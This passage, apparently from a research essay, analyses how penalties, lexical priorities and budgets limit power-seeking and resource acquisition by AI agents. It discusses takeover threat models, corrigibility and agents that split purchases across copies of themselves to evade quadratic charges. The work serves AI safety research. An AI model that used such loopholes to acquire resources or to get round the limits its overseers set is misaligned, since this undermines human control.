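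If we instead leave the outcomes as they were and subtract the charge separately, the probability falls below 1 at any positive charge. Some random agents care so little about the difference between their best and worst outcomes that even a tiny charge exceeds anything they could gain. Although each agent would accept a small enough charge, as Tarsney says, no single positive charge is small enough for all of them.

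The largest charge an agent would accept also depends on how many of the possible outcomes would satisfy it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets 1 from A and 11/12 from B, so it chooses A unless A carries an extra charge of more than 0.083. An agent that wants just one outcome gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B, so it chooses B unless B carries an extra charge of more than 0.139.

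Tarsney thinks the results are more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. An agent whose best outcome is worth 1 seeks absolute power at any total charge below 0.4 if its present prospects are worth 0.6, but only at a charge below 0.05 if they are worth 0.95. A designer can therefore deter the agent with a smaller charge by improving what it can achieve without more power.

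### How much power, and whose rewards

Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish what the case for catastrophic risk requires, which is that many agents would seek power *to a degree* that would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but an agent may want options in order to help people or save whales. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that random desires create only certain biases, such as a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. Thorstad adds, citing Gallow, that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

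Thorstad also doubts that counting arrangements tells us much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. The same objection applies to the arrangement that charges an agent for declining resources. It counts as part of the orbit, but a designer who charges for resources is unlikely to produce it by accident.

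One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had enough states, going there would be optimal for most reward functions, so designers could keep agents out of trouble by providing it. Thorstad says that defenders of the theorems give up the counting argument if they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same.

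Rewards built from features are a partial answer. If the reward depends on features that every Dreamland state has in common, the whole network counts as one option, and the rest of the argument can proceed. But the conclusion then depends on which features designers actually reward, which can't be derived from the theorems.

The best reply on the degree of power comes from Turner and Tadepalli, who prove that if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, and the agent can be retargeted to each, then at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If each extra unit of a resource opens up many more outcomes, most reward functions favour acquiring as much as possible. Suppose one end state needs no resources, ten need one unit each, a hundred need two, and so on up to a million that need six. If rewards are independent and uniform,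 the best state needs all six units for 90% of reward functions.

This reply works only while the resources are free. At a charge of 0.01 per unit, acquiring nothing is optimal for about 2.5% of reward functions, one unit for 15%, two for 56% and three for 26%. Acquiring four or more is optimal for fewer than one in 100,000. On average, the best of the hundred states that need two units is worth about 0.99, so the thousands and millions of states that need more units add less than their charge. The charge therefore leaves almost every agent with a reason to acquire some resources but removes nearly all reason to acquire many.

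With exponential rewards, the reply is much stronger. Each further unit multiplies the number of end states by ten, which raises the best reward by about 2.3 on average, however many units the agent already has. Even at a charge of 1 per unit, which equals the average reward, about 73% of reward functions favour acquiring all six units.

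## Charges that are quadratic, fixed or steep

A linear charge has the same rate for every unit, but a designer can instead let the rate vary with the quantity. Two features of the charge then matter most. The first is its slope at zero, which is the rate on the first small amount of the resource and determines whether an agent with diminishing returns acquires any. The second is how fast the charge grows, which limits how much the agent acquires when the stakes are high.

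One test case is the reward curve for repeated attempts at a task worth 1, W(n) = 1 − e^(−0.5n), where the agent can buy any fraction of a unit. Reward initially rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit, so a linear charge of 0.5 or more per unit stops the agent from buying any.

### Quadratic charges

If the agent pays an² for n units, each further sliver costs it 2an per unit. That rate is zero when n is zero, however large a is. The agent therefore always buys something if the first sliver has any positive marginal value. It stops buying where

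0.5e^(−0.5n) = 2an,

which gives about 3.8 units at a = 0.01, 0.22 at a = 1 and 0.025 at a = 10. For large a the answer is close to 1/(4a), so making the charge ten times as high cuts the purchase to a tenth but never to zero.

How much this matters depends on how finely the resource can be divided. An agent that must acquire whole units is charged *a* for the first one, which is worth 0.39, so it acquires nothing once *a* reaches 0.39. If it can acquire thousandths of a unit, the smallest acquisition adds about 0.0005 to its reward and incurs a charge of a millionth of *a*, so *a* must reach about 500 before the agent acquires nothing. Under a linear charge, the same change raises the threshold only from 0.39 to 0.5.

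Optimisation theory has a general version of this result. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* covers methods that replace a constraint with a penalty for violating it. If the penalty is µ/2 times the square of the violation, the solution still breaks the constraint by roughly the constraint's multiplier (its shadow price) divided by µ. For the rule "acquire nothing", the multiplier is 0.5 and µ is 2a, so at a = 10 the predicted violation is 0.5/20 = 0.025 units, as above.

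### The linear charge as an exact penalty

A penalty is exact if some finite weight on it makes the solution obey the constraint fully. The standard example is a weight times the size of the violation, without squaring. An agent that holds n units violates "acquire nothing" by n, so the exact penalty for that rule is a linear charge, c·n, where c is the weight.

Nocedal and Wright prove that a smooth penalty can't remove the incentive for small violations. A penalty that is never negative, and is zero when the agent obeys the rule, has its minimum there. If it is smooth, its slope at that point must be zero, so the gain from a small enough violation exceeds the penalty. An exact penalty, which does remove the incentive, therefore needs a kink. A linear charge has one at n = 0, because it rises at rate c above zero and there is nothing to charge for below it.

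The exactness theorem applies at a strict local solution that meets the usual first-order conditions, and it requires a weight larger than the biggest multiplier. It guarantees only that obeying the rule is a local optimum, meaning that it beats small departures. This is a limitation for resources that help only in bulk, as in the task that needs twenty units. The multiplier there is zero, so any positive charge makes buying nothing a local optimum, even when the agent would do better to buy all twenty.

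Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, shows that a finite weight exists, again locally, exactly when the problem is "calm", meaning that loosening the constraint by a small amount u improves the best value by at most a fixed multiple of u. With the curve W(n) = √n, the problem is not calm at zero, because a small allowance u is worth √u, which exceeds any fixed multiple of u when u is small enough. No linear charge therefore keeps an agent with that curve at zero. Burke also cites a result that, under mild conditions, almost every small change to the constraint restores calmness. For example, if the designer lets the √n agent have a hundredth of a unit free, a charge of 5 per unit above that is enough to hold it there.

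Burke cites a theorem by the mathematician Frank Clarke for a guarantee against both large and small departures. A charge at least as high as the steepest slope anywhere on the reward curve is enough, but this can be far more than necessary. In Wan and colleagues' model of hard reasoning tasks, the steepest slope was about eight times the threshold charge.

### The same result for policies

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, restate these facts for reinforcement learning, where the constraint is a limit d on a policy's expected total cost. Quadratic penalties typically become exact only as their weight goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink are exact at a finite weight. Their example comes from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who subtract

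κ · max(0, expected cost − d)

and prove the penalty exact once κ reaches the largest multiplier.

If the cost is the number of units acquired and d is zero, the "max" has no effect, because the expected number of units can't be negative. The penalty is then κ per unit, so the objective is the ordinary charged one, with κ as c.

The policy version also fixes the problem with resources that help only in bulk, because a policy can randomise. On average, an agent that buys the twenty units with probability 1/20 acquires one unit and gains a twentieth of the task's value. The reward therefore increases with expected acquisition, starting from zero acquisition, at a rate equal to the best average gain per unit, which is the threshold charge c*. The multiplier of "acquire nothing" equals the threshold charge whether or not returns diminish.

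Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy acquires strictly less than the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero because acquisition can't be negative. The result still holds in a finite MDP, because the graph of the best reward against expected acquisition consists of finitely many straight pieces and so has a finite slope at zero. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for κ equal to the largest multiplier, which is slightly too strong. If each unit adds 0.5 to the reward and incurs a charge of 0.5, the agent is indifferent between acquiring nothing and acquiring everything.

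Zhang and colleagues show that when a training algorithm estimates the penalty from an earlier policy's behaviour, its worst-case error grows in proportion to κ, so a very high charge is not necessarily the safest choice. Smooth penalties remain popular partly because they are easier to optimise. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a squared penalty for its main method and recommends the exact penalty for analysing problems that already have kinks.

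A designer can also add the linear and quadratic charges together. Suppose the designer underestimates the threshold and sets c at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Under the linear charge alone, the agent then buys 0.45 units. If the charge is 0.4n + n², it buys only about 0.04, compared with 0.22 under n² alone. The linear part offsets most of the value of the first small amount, so the quadratic part has to offset only the rest. Nocedal and Wright describe augmented Lagrangian methods, which use the same combination and keep improving the estimate of c. Belouadah and colleagues propose a training method that also combines a linear charge with a quadratic correction, which applies only while the policy is over its limit.

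### Fixed fees and falling rates

A fixed fee is a single payment for acquiring any amount. Once the agent has paid it, further units are free, so it takes everything that helps even slightly. With a supply of twenty units and the same W, the agent buys all twenty at any fee below about 1 and none above that, so no fee leads it to choose a moderate amount.

A fee for exceeding a budget should cause the same trouble, since an agent already over budget has no further reason to economise. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested such fees on language-model agents with budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps. In one version, a success within budget earned 1, a failure within budget earned 0, and any overspending earned −1. Agents trained this way generally stayed within budget most often, and any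 overspending was comparatively small. This may be because the fee also cancels the reward for success, so an agent that has overspent gains nothing by spending more to finish the task. If it kept the reward after being charged, it would have reason to continue.

The harsh fee also made agents less successful. Their rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for a version in which overspending earned 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh fee makes agents hesitant near the limit.

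Concave charges, whose rate falls as the quantity rises, lie between the fixed fee and the linear charge. A charge of b√n has an infinite slope at zero, so very small purchases are never worthwhile. With the same W, the agent buys about 2.9 units at b = 0.4 and nothing once b exceeds about 0.45. It never chooses an amount between zero and 2.5 units. A concave charge therefore deters small purchases more than large ones, which is the opposite of what a designer worried about large purchases wants.

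A charge whose per-unit rate falls as use grows can suit efficiency. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, wanted language models to answer easy mathematics problems briefly without cutting short their work on hard ones. They gave a correct answer a reward of 1 + α/(length)^γ and a wrong answer 0. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, lengthening a correct answer from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the reward by 0.068, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only 0.008. The charge per token is nearly ninety times as high in the first case.

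A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way used 87% fewer tokens on school-level problems and 29% fewer on competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1% on the school-level problems and rose from 54.7% to 55.7% on the competition problems. The shape of the charge may not explain much of the savings, however, because a rival method that rescales the penalty to be equally strong on short and long answers made similar cuts of 86% and 24%, though it lost six points of accuracy on the competition problems.

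### Steep charges and barriers

A designer who accepts moderate acquisition can keep the charge low up to some level and make it rise sharply after that. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models to reason, does this with response length. The penalty is zero until the response comes within a set distance of the maximum length, so shorter responses have no reason to be briefer. It then rises linearly to 1. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so continuing from the point where the penalty starts to the maximum length increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points.

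The rate beyond the chosen level has to exceed the marginal value of the resource there, by the same exact-penalty argument with "acquire at most B" in place of "acquire nothing". Lamb and colleagues tested a version of *DAPO*'s ramp that starts at the budget, reaches 0.5 at twice the budget and then stays flat. Success is worth 1, so an agent that succeeds still keeps at least 0.5, however much it uses. They also tested a charge that started twice as steeply at the budget and approached 1. Agents trained with the ramp came 14.0 points below the best method on average, and those trained with the steeper charge came 3.8 points below.

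That fits the theory, but a third charge, which had the same slope as the ramp but started at the first unit instead of at the budget, also came within 3.8 points of the best method. If an optimal agent still found the last unit within budget worth acquiring, it would face the same rate on the next unit under either charge. The early charge may have helped because agents can't predict exactly when they will finish, so a habit of using less leaves them some slack. Lamb and colleagues trained most methods only once per setting, so small differences between methods mean little.

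A barrier charge goes to infinity as the quantity approaches a limit. Suppose the agent pays −0.1 ln(1 − n/5), which is unbounded as n approaches five units. The rate on the first sliver is only 0.02, and the agent buys 3.7 units. If the task is worth 100 instead of 1, it buys 4.98. No stakes, however high, would take it to five. (A cap that the agent simply can't exceed is a different device, since it puts no price on the units below it.)

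Barriers can't enforce "acquire nothing". With the limit at zero, even an agent that acquired nothing would face an infinite charge, so it would have no acceptable option.

The table compares these charges for the same W, with a supply of twenty units that the agent can divide as finely as it likes.

| Charge for n units | Rate on the first sliver | Units bought, task worth 1 | Units bought, task worth 100 |
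|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.1 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.5n | 0.5 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.01n² | 0 | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| n² | 0 | 0.22 | 3.8 |
| 10n² | 0 | 0.025 | 1.3 |
| 0.5n + n² | 0.5 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fixed fee of 0.5 | a jump of 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4√n | infinite | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.5√n | infinite | 0 | 13.2 |
| −0.1 ln(1 − n/5) | 0.02 | 3.7 | 4.98 |

At low stakes, charges of 0.5n and 0.5√n stop the agent from buying anything, while a charge of n² lets it buy a little. At high stakes, the agent buys more than twice as much under 0.5n as under n².

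The difference is greater still for an open-ended goal. If every unit adds 0.5, however many the agent already has, an agent facing a linear charge of 0.49 per unit acquires everything it can reach. Under a quadratic charge of 0.01n², it stops at 25 units. Even a quadratic charge can fail if returns increase fast enough. Nocedal and Wright give an example in which the objective improves with the square of a variable, and a quadratic penalty with too small a weight fails to limit that variable.

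### Splitting a purchase

Quadratic, steep and barrier charges are all convex, meaning the rate rises with the quantity. If the designer charges each holder separately, the agent can lower its total charge by dividing its resources among several holders, such as copies of itself or separate accounts. With a quadratic charge and a = 1, the charge for one holder of ten units is 10² = 100. For ten holders with one unit each, it is 1 apiece, or 10 in total. The total quadratic charge for m holders who share n units equally is a × n²/m.

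If the agent can divide the resource and add holders freely, it can make the total charge as small as it likes. If units are indivisible, the lowest total it can reach is a·n, with one unit per holder, so splitting turns the quadratic charge into a linear one.

If the agent also pays s for each holder it uses, the cheapest arrangement gives each holder √(s/a) units. The total cost is then again linear, at 2√(as) per unit. With a = 1 and s = 0.01, the effective charge is 0.2 per unit, and the agent buys about 1.8 units spread over 18 holders, instead of the 0.22 it would buy alone. Multiplying a by 100 raises the effective rate only tenfold.

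The agent can also split purchases over time. If the charge at each step is the square of the number of units bought, the charge for ten units is 100 in one step but totals 1 when they are spread evenly over a hundred steps. Squaring the running total instead prevents this, but the agent can still split purchases among copies.

Concave charges and fixed fees encourage agents to pool their purchases, which concentrates resources in one place. If the charge for n units is 0.4√n, two agents that each buy four units pay 1.6 in total, while a single buyer of all eight pays 1.13. Only a linear charge gives the same total however the agents divide or combine their purchases.

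### Choosing a shape

A designer who wants no acquisition at all needs a charge with a positive slope at zero. A linear charge above the threshold is the simplest choice, and adding a quadratic term limits the damage if the threshold estimate is too low.

A quadratic charge suits a designer who wants every task to get a little of a divisible resource, including tasks whose gain per unit is below c, which a linear charge would cut off. This advantage disappears for tasks that need many units at once. For example, the charge for a task that needs twenty units is 400a, and the agent declines the task if that exceeds the reward.

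A charge that starts low and grows steeply has clear advantages over a linear one when the aim is to prevent only very large acquisitions. If no task is worth more than 1, a charge of 0.000001n² for n units rules out acquiring more than a thousand units, as does a linear charge of 0.001n. But the quadratic charge for twenty tool calls is only 0.0004, a fiftieth of the linear charge. If the maximum reward rises tenfold, the linear limit rises to 10,000 units, while the quadratic limit rises only to about 3,200.

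These advantages depend on whether the designer can tell which holdings belong to the same agent. A single agent that seizes a million units incurs a linear charge of 1,000 or a quadratic charge of a million. If it spreads the units over a million copies of itself that the designer charges separately, the linear charges still total 1,000, but the quadratic charges total 1.

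## Lexical priority and hard budgets

All the charges considered so far let the agent trade task reward against units at some rate. A designer can avoid setting a rate by using lexical priority or a hard budget. Under lexical priority, the agent compares policies on one objective and considers a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when they share the first. Under a hard budget, the agent does as well as it can without exceeding a fixed quantity.

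*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines lexical order by comparing policies' expected totals. Let U(π) be the expected number of units that policy π uses, and V(π) its expected task reward. An agent that ranks resource use first prefers π₁ to π₂ if U(π₁) is lower, or if the two are equal and V(π₁) is higher. An agent that ranks the task first compares V and uses U only to break ties.

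### Resource use first

The programming agent can answer at once without using any compute, so if it ranks minimizing resource use first, it buys no compute even when the task is worth a million. Under a linear charge of 0.05, it bought ten units once the task was worth 100.

An agent that ranks saving units above its task reward still acquires whatever lowers its lifetime use. The coding agent, for example, still writes its program, because the program saves more units on later tasks than it takes to write. Under a linear charge, a large enough penalty kept that agent off a forbidden server. Under lexical priority, the agent ignores any penalty in its task reward, however large, so the designer would have to rank the rule against using the server above saving units. A linear charge limits what an agent will sacrifice to save a unit, and lexical priority removes that limit. If every task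 takes some units and the agent can decline its tasks or shut itself down, it does so.

### The task first

When an agent ranks success at its task strictly above the charge, the charge only breaks ties. This prevents pure waste, because an agent with two equally good routes to success takes the one that uses fewer resources. But the agent will use any quantity of resources for any gain in the odds of success. With repeated attempts at k = 0.5, it makes the twentieth attempt even though that raises the chance of success by only about 0.00003. If the supply of resources is limited, the agent acquires all of it. If the supply is unlimited, no quantity is best, because one more attempt always helps a little.

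A charge of one trillionth per unit would stop the same agent after 54 attempts. Ranking the task first therefore limits acquisition less than almost any positive charge does, except on tasks where extra resources eventually add exactly nothing.

### A finite charge with the same optimum

In a finite MDP, an ordinary linear charge can reproduce the policy that is best when resource use comes first. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so some pair has the largest gap in task value, ΔV, and some pair has the smallest nonzero gap in expected use, δ. A policy that uses more than the minimum uses at least δ more units and gains at most ΔV, so its net gain is at most ΔV − cδ. That is negative if

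c > ΔV/δ.

All policies with the minimum use incur the same charge, so the agent picks whichever of them does best on the task. Randomising doesn't help, because it only averages the results of deterministic policies. If the largest gap in task value is 1 and the smallest gap in use is 0.001, any charge above 1,000 per unit is enough. A much smaller charge may also be enough, since the two gaps may come from different policies.

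By the same reasoning, ranking the task first instead requires c to be below the smallest nonzero gap in task value divided by the largest gap in resource use. If those gaps are 0.001 and 1,000, c has to be below one millionth.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses weights of this kind to build an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts, which in order of priority are deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, honesty, low impact and task performance. Task utility lies between −B and B, so it can vary by at most 2B. The weight on low impact must be more than 2B/|c_min| times the weight on task performance, where |c_min| is at most 1 and corresponds to δ. If task utility were unbounded, no finite ratio would be enough.

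A charge barely above the bound is reliable only if the agent optimises perfectly. Nayebi proves that when the agent's planning and its learned utilities are slightly wrong, the probability of a safety failure is at most the total error times a constant, and that this constant grows as the weights approach their bounds. The same is true of the single charge. With ΔV = 1 and δ = 0.001, a charge of 2,000 makes every policy that overuses resources worse than the optimum by at least 1. An agent whose expected net reward is within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore choose such policies at most 1% of the time. At a charge of 1,001, the margin is only 0.001, and the same agent could overuse resources every time. But a higher charge also increases the effect of errors in counting resources. At 2,000 per unit, a miscount of 0.001 units changes the net reward by 2, which is twice the largest gap in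 task value.

### Where no finite charge is enough

The bound fails when there is no smallest gap in use, for example when the agent can buy any fraction of a unit. Small gaps are a problem only if the gain per unit grows without limit as the quantity shrinks, as it does for the reward curve √n.

A large collection of tasks can cause the same problem. Suppose every task is worth 1, and the first needs one unit, the second half a unit, the third a third of a unit, and so on without end. The threshold charge is then 100 for the hundredth task and a million for the millionth. Any charge the designer picks is too low for most of the tasks, while an agent that ranks low resource use first declines them all.

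Even in a finite MDP, a charge reproduces only the best policy under lexical priority, not the ranking of the others. Suppose one version of the programming agent buys nothing and deliberately gives a wrong answer every time, for a value of 0. A second version buys ten units with a probability of one in a million and otherwise answers at once, for a value of about 0.6 and an expected use of 0.00001 units. If resource use takes priority, the first version ranks higher. A linear charge gives the same ranking only if it is above about 60,000 per unit. If the second version buys with a probability of one in a billion, the charge must be above about 60 million. The required charge grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so no single charge ranks every such pair correctly.

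Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no ordinary reward function reproduces the lexical ranking of all policies, unless one of the objectives is constant across policies or the objectives rank policies identically or in exactly opposite ways. They argue that the full ranking matters because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward has to compare imperfect policies correctly. In this example, though, the linear charge arguably ranks the policies more sensibly, since few designers would want the saboteur.

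### Axioms for lexical preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of a single number when its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. The first three require that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which it prefers. The fourth, continuity, requires that if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the first three axioms maximises a list of numbers in lexical order, and that the list may need more than one number if continuity fails.

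*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to MDPs and gives a simple condition under which a single reward cannot represent an agent's preferences. Under its "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The agent is never indifferent between a safe lottery and a mixture that includes the bad outcome, so continuity fails. Two numbers are enough to describe such an agent. It first compares the probabilities of avoiding the bad outcome and, if these are equal, compares expected utility.

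If a designer makes "acquiring any resources" the bad outcome, the agent will be indifferent between acquiring one unit and a million, since both count as the same bad outcome. In the version for decisions over time, nothing that happens after the bad outcome affects the agent's utility, so an agent that acquired one unit by accident would have no reason to stop there. To make every unit matter, the designer has to put the number of units first in the list, which the more general theorem allows.

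Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that every finite lexical MDP with discount factors below 1 has, like its ordinary counterpart, a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. They acknowledge that objectives nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. The finite-charge bound is one case where a single reward suffices.

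### Learning a lexical policy

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give two families of learning algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. One family separately estimates each action's value for each objective. In each state, it discards every action whose first-objective value is more than a tolerance τ below the best, repeats this with the next objective, and chooses among the actions that remain. They prove that it converges to the lexical optimum if τ is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. The finite charge depends on much the same gap, which a designer usually can't know beforehand. With a larger tolerance, the loss on the first objective can reach τ/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.01 units per decision allows a total excess of one unit.

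The other family of algorithms improves the first objective, then improves the second on the condition that the first doesn't get noticeably worse. To enforce that condition, these algorithms put weights on the higher-priority objectives and adjust them during training, so in practice they follow a weighted sum with changing weights.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained-learning methods in environments with a reward and a safety cost. Their algorithms ranked the cost first. In a task where a cart balances a pole and should stay in a safe area, their value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on 10% of steps, the same algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. Two algorithms from the second family earned the most reward there and were about as safe as most competing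 methods.

In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy intersection, and no method learned to collide noticeably less often than an agent acting at random. The lexical algorithms still learned to reach the destination more often, which the paper describes as failing gracefully. A designer whose first priority was limiting resource use might disagree, because an agent that failed this way would pursue its task without reducing its resource use.

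A later paper, *LPPG-RL* (2025), criticises these methods because their thresholds must be tuned to the scale of each reward. It also notes that the value-based methods have to list every available action, so they can't handle continuous actions. *LPPG-RL* replaces the thresholds with a step that adjusts each update so that it doesn't conflict with higher-priority objectives.

### When ties almost never happen

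The lower objective matters only when options tie on the higher one, and uncertainty usually eliminates ties. Suppose an agent has two ways to do a job that it can't refuse. One uses 4.0000 units on average and succeeds 60% of the time, and the other uses 4.0001 units and succeeds 99% of the time. If minimizing resource use comes first, the agent chooses the first method. An agent that estimates its use from experience will nearly always find a small difference like this, so its task reward almost never affects what it does. The agent that earned nothing in the grid may have had this problem, because with random pushes, even a slightly longer detour around the unsafe squares could lower the risk.

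The objection is weaker when the agent can guarantee zero use. If the count includes only the agent's own purchases, every policy that buys nothing ties at zero, and the agent can choose the most useful of them. The ties disappear once the count includes things the agent only partly controls, such as the energy a shared server uses on its behalf.

The problem is harder to avoid when the task takes priority over saving resources. There is almost always some further check that might raise the chance of success by one in a billion, so the agent almost never finds two options tied on the task, which is when it would choose the one that uses fewer resources.

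Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) point out in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that an agent following a strict order would refuse a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost. They respond by adding slack, which lets the agent fall short of the best result on a higher objective by a set amount to improve a lower one, and they tested the idea on routes for semi-autonomous driving. With a slack of 0.01 units, the agent above would choose the method that succeeds 99% of the time. But slack on resource use is a budget, set at the minimum possible use plus the slack.

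### Hard budgets

A constrained MDP states the budget directly. The agent chooses the policy that

maximises V(π) subject to U(π) ≤ B,

where B is the budget. If B is zero and the agent can do without resources, this gives the same best policy as ranking resource use first. If B is larger, the agent is free to use anything up to B, and saving units within the budget earns it nothing.

Because U is an average, the agent can exceed such a budget in individual runs. A budget of one unit, for example, permits a policy that takes a million units with a probability of one in a million. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai et al., 2023) distinguishes this kind of budget from one that must hold in every run and from one that the agent may exceed with at most some small probability. A designer worried about a single large seizure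 of resources needs one of the two stricter kinds.

Their method adds the running total of use to the state, so that the agent can tell how much of the budget remains. If a run exceeds the budget, the agent loses λ times the total use in that run. An infinite λ enforces the budget in every run. To keep the probability of exceeding it below α, a sufficient λ is

(best value with no budget − best value with a strict budget) / (αB).

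For the programming agent with a budget of five units, too small for the ten-unit purchase, the two values are 0.9 and 0.6. At α = 1%, the formula gives λ = 6 per unit. Any λ above 0.03 would stop this agent from buying, so the guarantee requires a charge two hundred times as high as necessary.

An average budget also makes the right action depend on events that didn't happen. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns 1 but subtracts 1 from a second total, whose average may not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 and adds 1 to the second total. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its best policy is to always move from the left. If it starts on the left 75% of the time, it should move in only a third of those cases, and if it always starts there,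 it should never move. Unlike a lexical MDP, this problem has no single memoryless policy that is best for all starting probabilities.

The best policy may also have to randomise, which Szepesvári admits is hard to defend when someone asks why a system acted as it did. But if the policy must be deterministic, even finding out whether any such policy meets the constraints is computationally intractable in general.

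### The price that adjusts

The standard way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the budget back into a charge. Its Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(U(π) − B).

For any fixed λ, the term λB is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary linear charge of λ per unit. The designer starts with some λ and repeatedly changes it to

max(0, λ + η(U − B)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the agent uses more than B and falls, though never below zero, while it uses less.

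*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested this approach on six simulated robots, with average motor torque as the resource and a limit of 25%, and compared it with charges fixed throughout training. Each cell gives the torque used and the reward earned.

| Robot | No charge | Fixed charge of 0.1 | Fixed charge of 100 | Adjusting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
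| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |

With the adjusting price, three of the six robots stayed within the limit, and the other three exceeded it by less than two percentage points. For the swimmer and the half-cheetah, the fixed charges that met the limit eliminated most of the reward. The adjusting price clearly failed for the walker, which met the limit with no charge and earned more than five times as much reward that way. The humanoid used the most torque at the highest charge, which an optimal agent would never do, so some of these differences reflect imperfect training rather than the incentives.

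### A budget that no fixed price can meet

Sometimes the right price exists but doesn't determine what the agent should do. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves between a base and two regions it monitors. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at the base. The agent can solve this by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability in every state, which splits its time equally among the three places.

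Now suppose the designer replaces the requirements with fixed rewards. Each step at the base earns 1, each step in the first region earns λ₁, and each step in the second earns λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions to get a third each. If either weight is above 1, the agent does best by staying in the region with the higher weight. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal, and the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the required one.

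A resource budget can cause the same failure. Suppose the programming agent faces an endless series of tasks and may use five units per task on average. On each task it can buy either ten units or none, so its best policy is to buy on half the tasks, which gives a success rate of 75%. At a fixed charge below 0.03 per unit it buys every time, and above 0.03 it never buys. At exactly 0.03, any rate of buying is optimal. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* places such problems in a wider class of goals that no fixed reward over states and actions can express.

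Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the current price part of what the agent observes. They train it to act well at every price, and keep adjusting the price after training, while the agent works. Suppose the programming agent's price starts at 0.029. After each task, it rises by 0.0004 for every unit bought above five, or falls by 0.0004 for every unit below five, so the price reflects how far the agent has gone over or under its budget so far. The agent buys ten units, which raises the price to 0.031. It then buys none, which lowers the price to 0.029. This cycle repeats, so the agent buys on exactly half the tasks, as required.

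They prove that, if some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1 and the reward is at most ηb²/2 below the optimum. Here b is the largest possible deviation from a requirement in one step. For the programming agent, the bound is 0.0004 × 25/2 = 0.005. In a larger test, an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

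The guarantee covers only long-run averages. At any moment, the agent's policy would break the budget or waste it if it continued, so a designer can't stop adjusting the price and keep the current policy. Szepesvári argues that the usual training methods, including that of Tessler and colleagues, make this worse by changing the price slowly and the policy quickly. In a small simulation, a policy trained that way kept swinging between its two extremes, while one that changed more slowly than the price settled on the right mixture.

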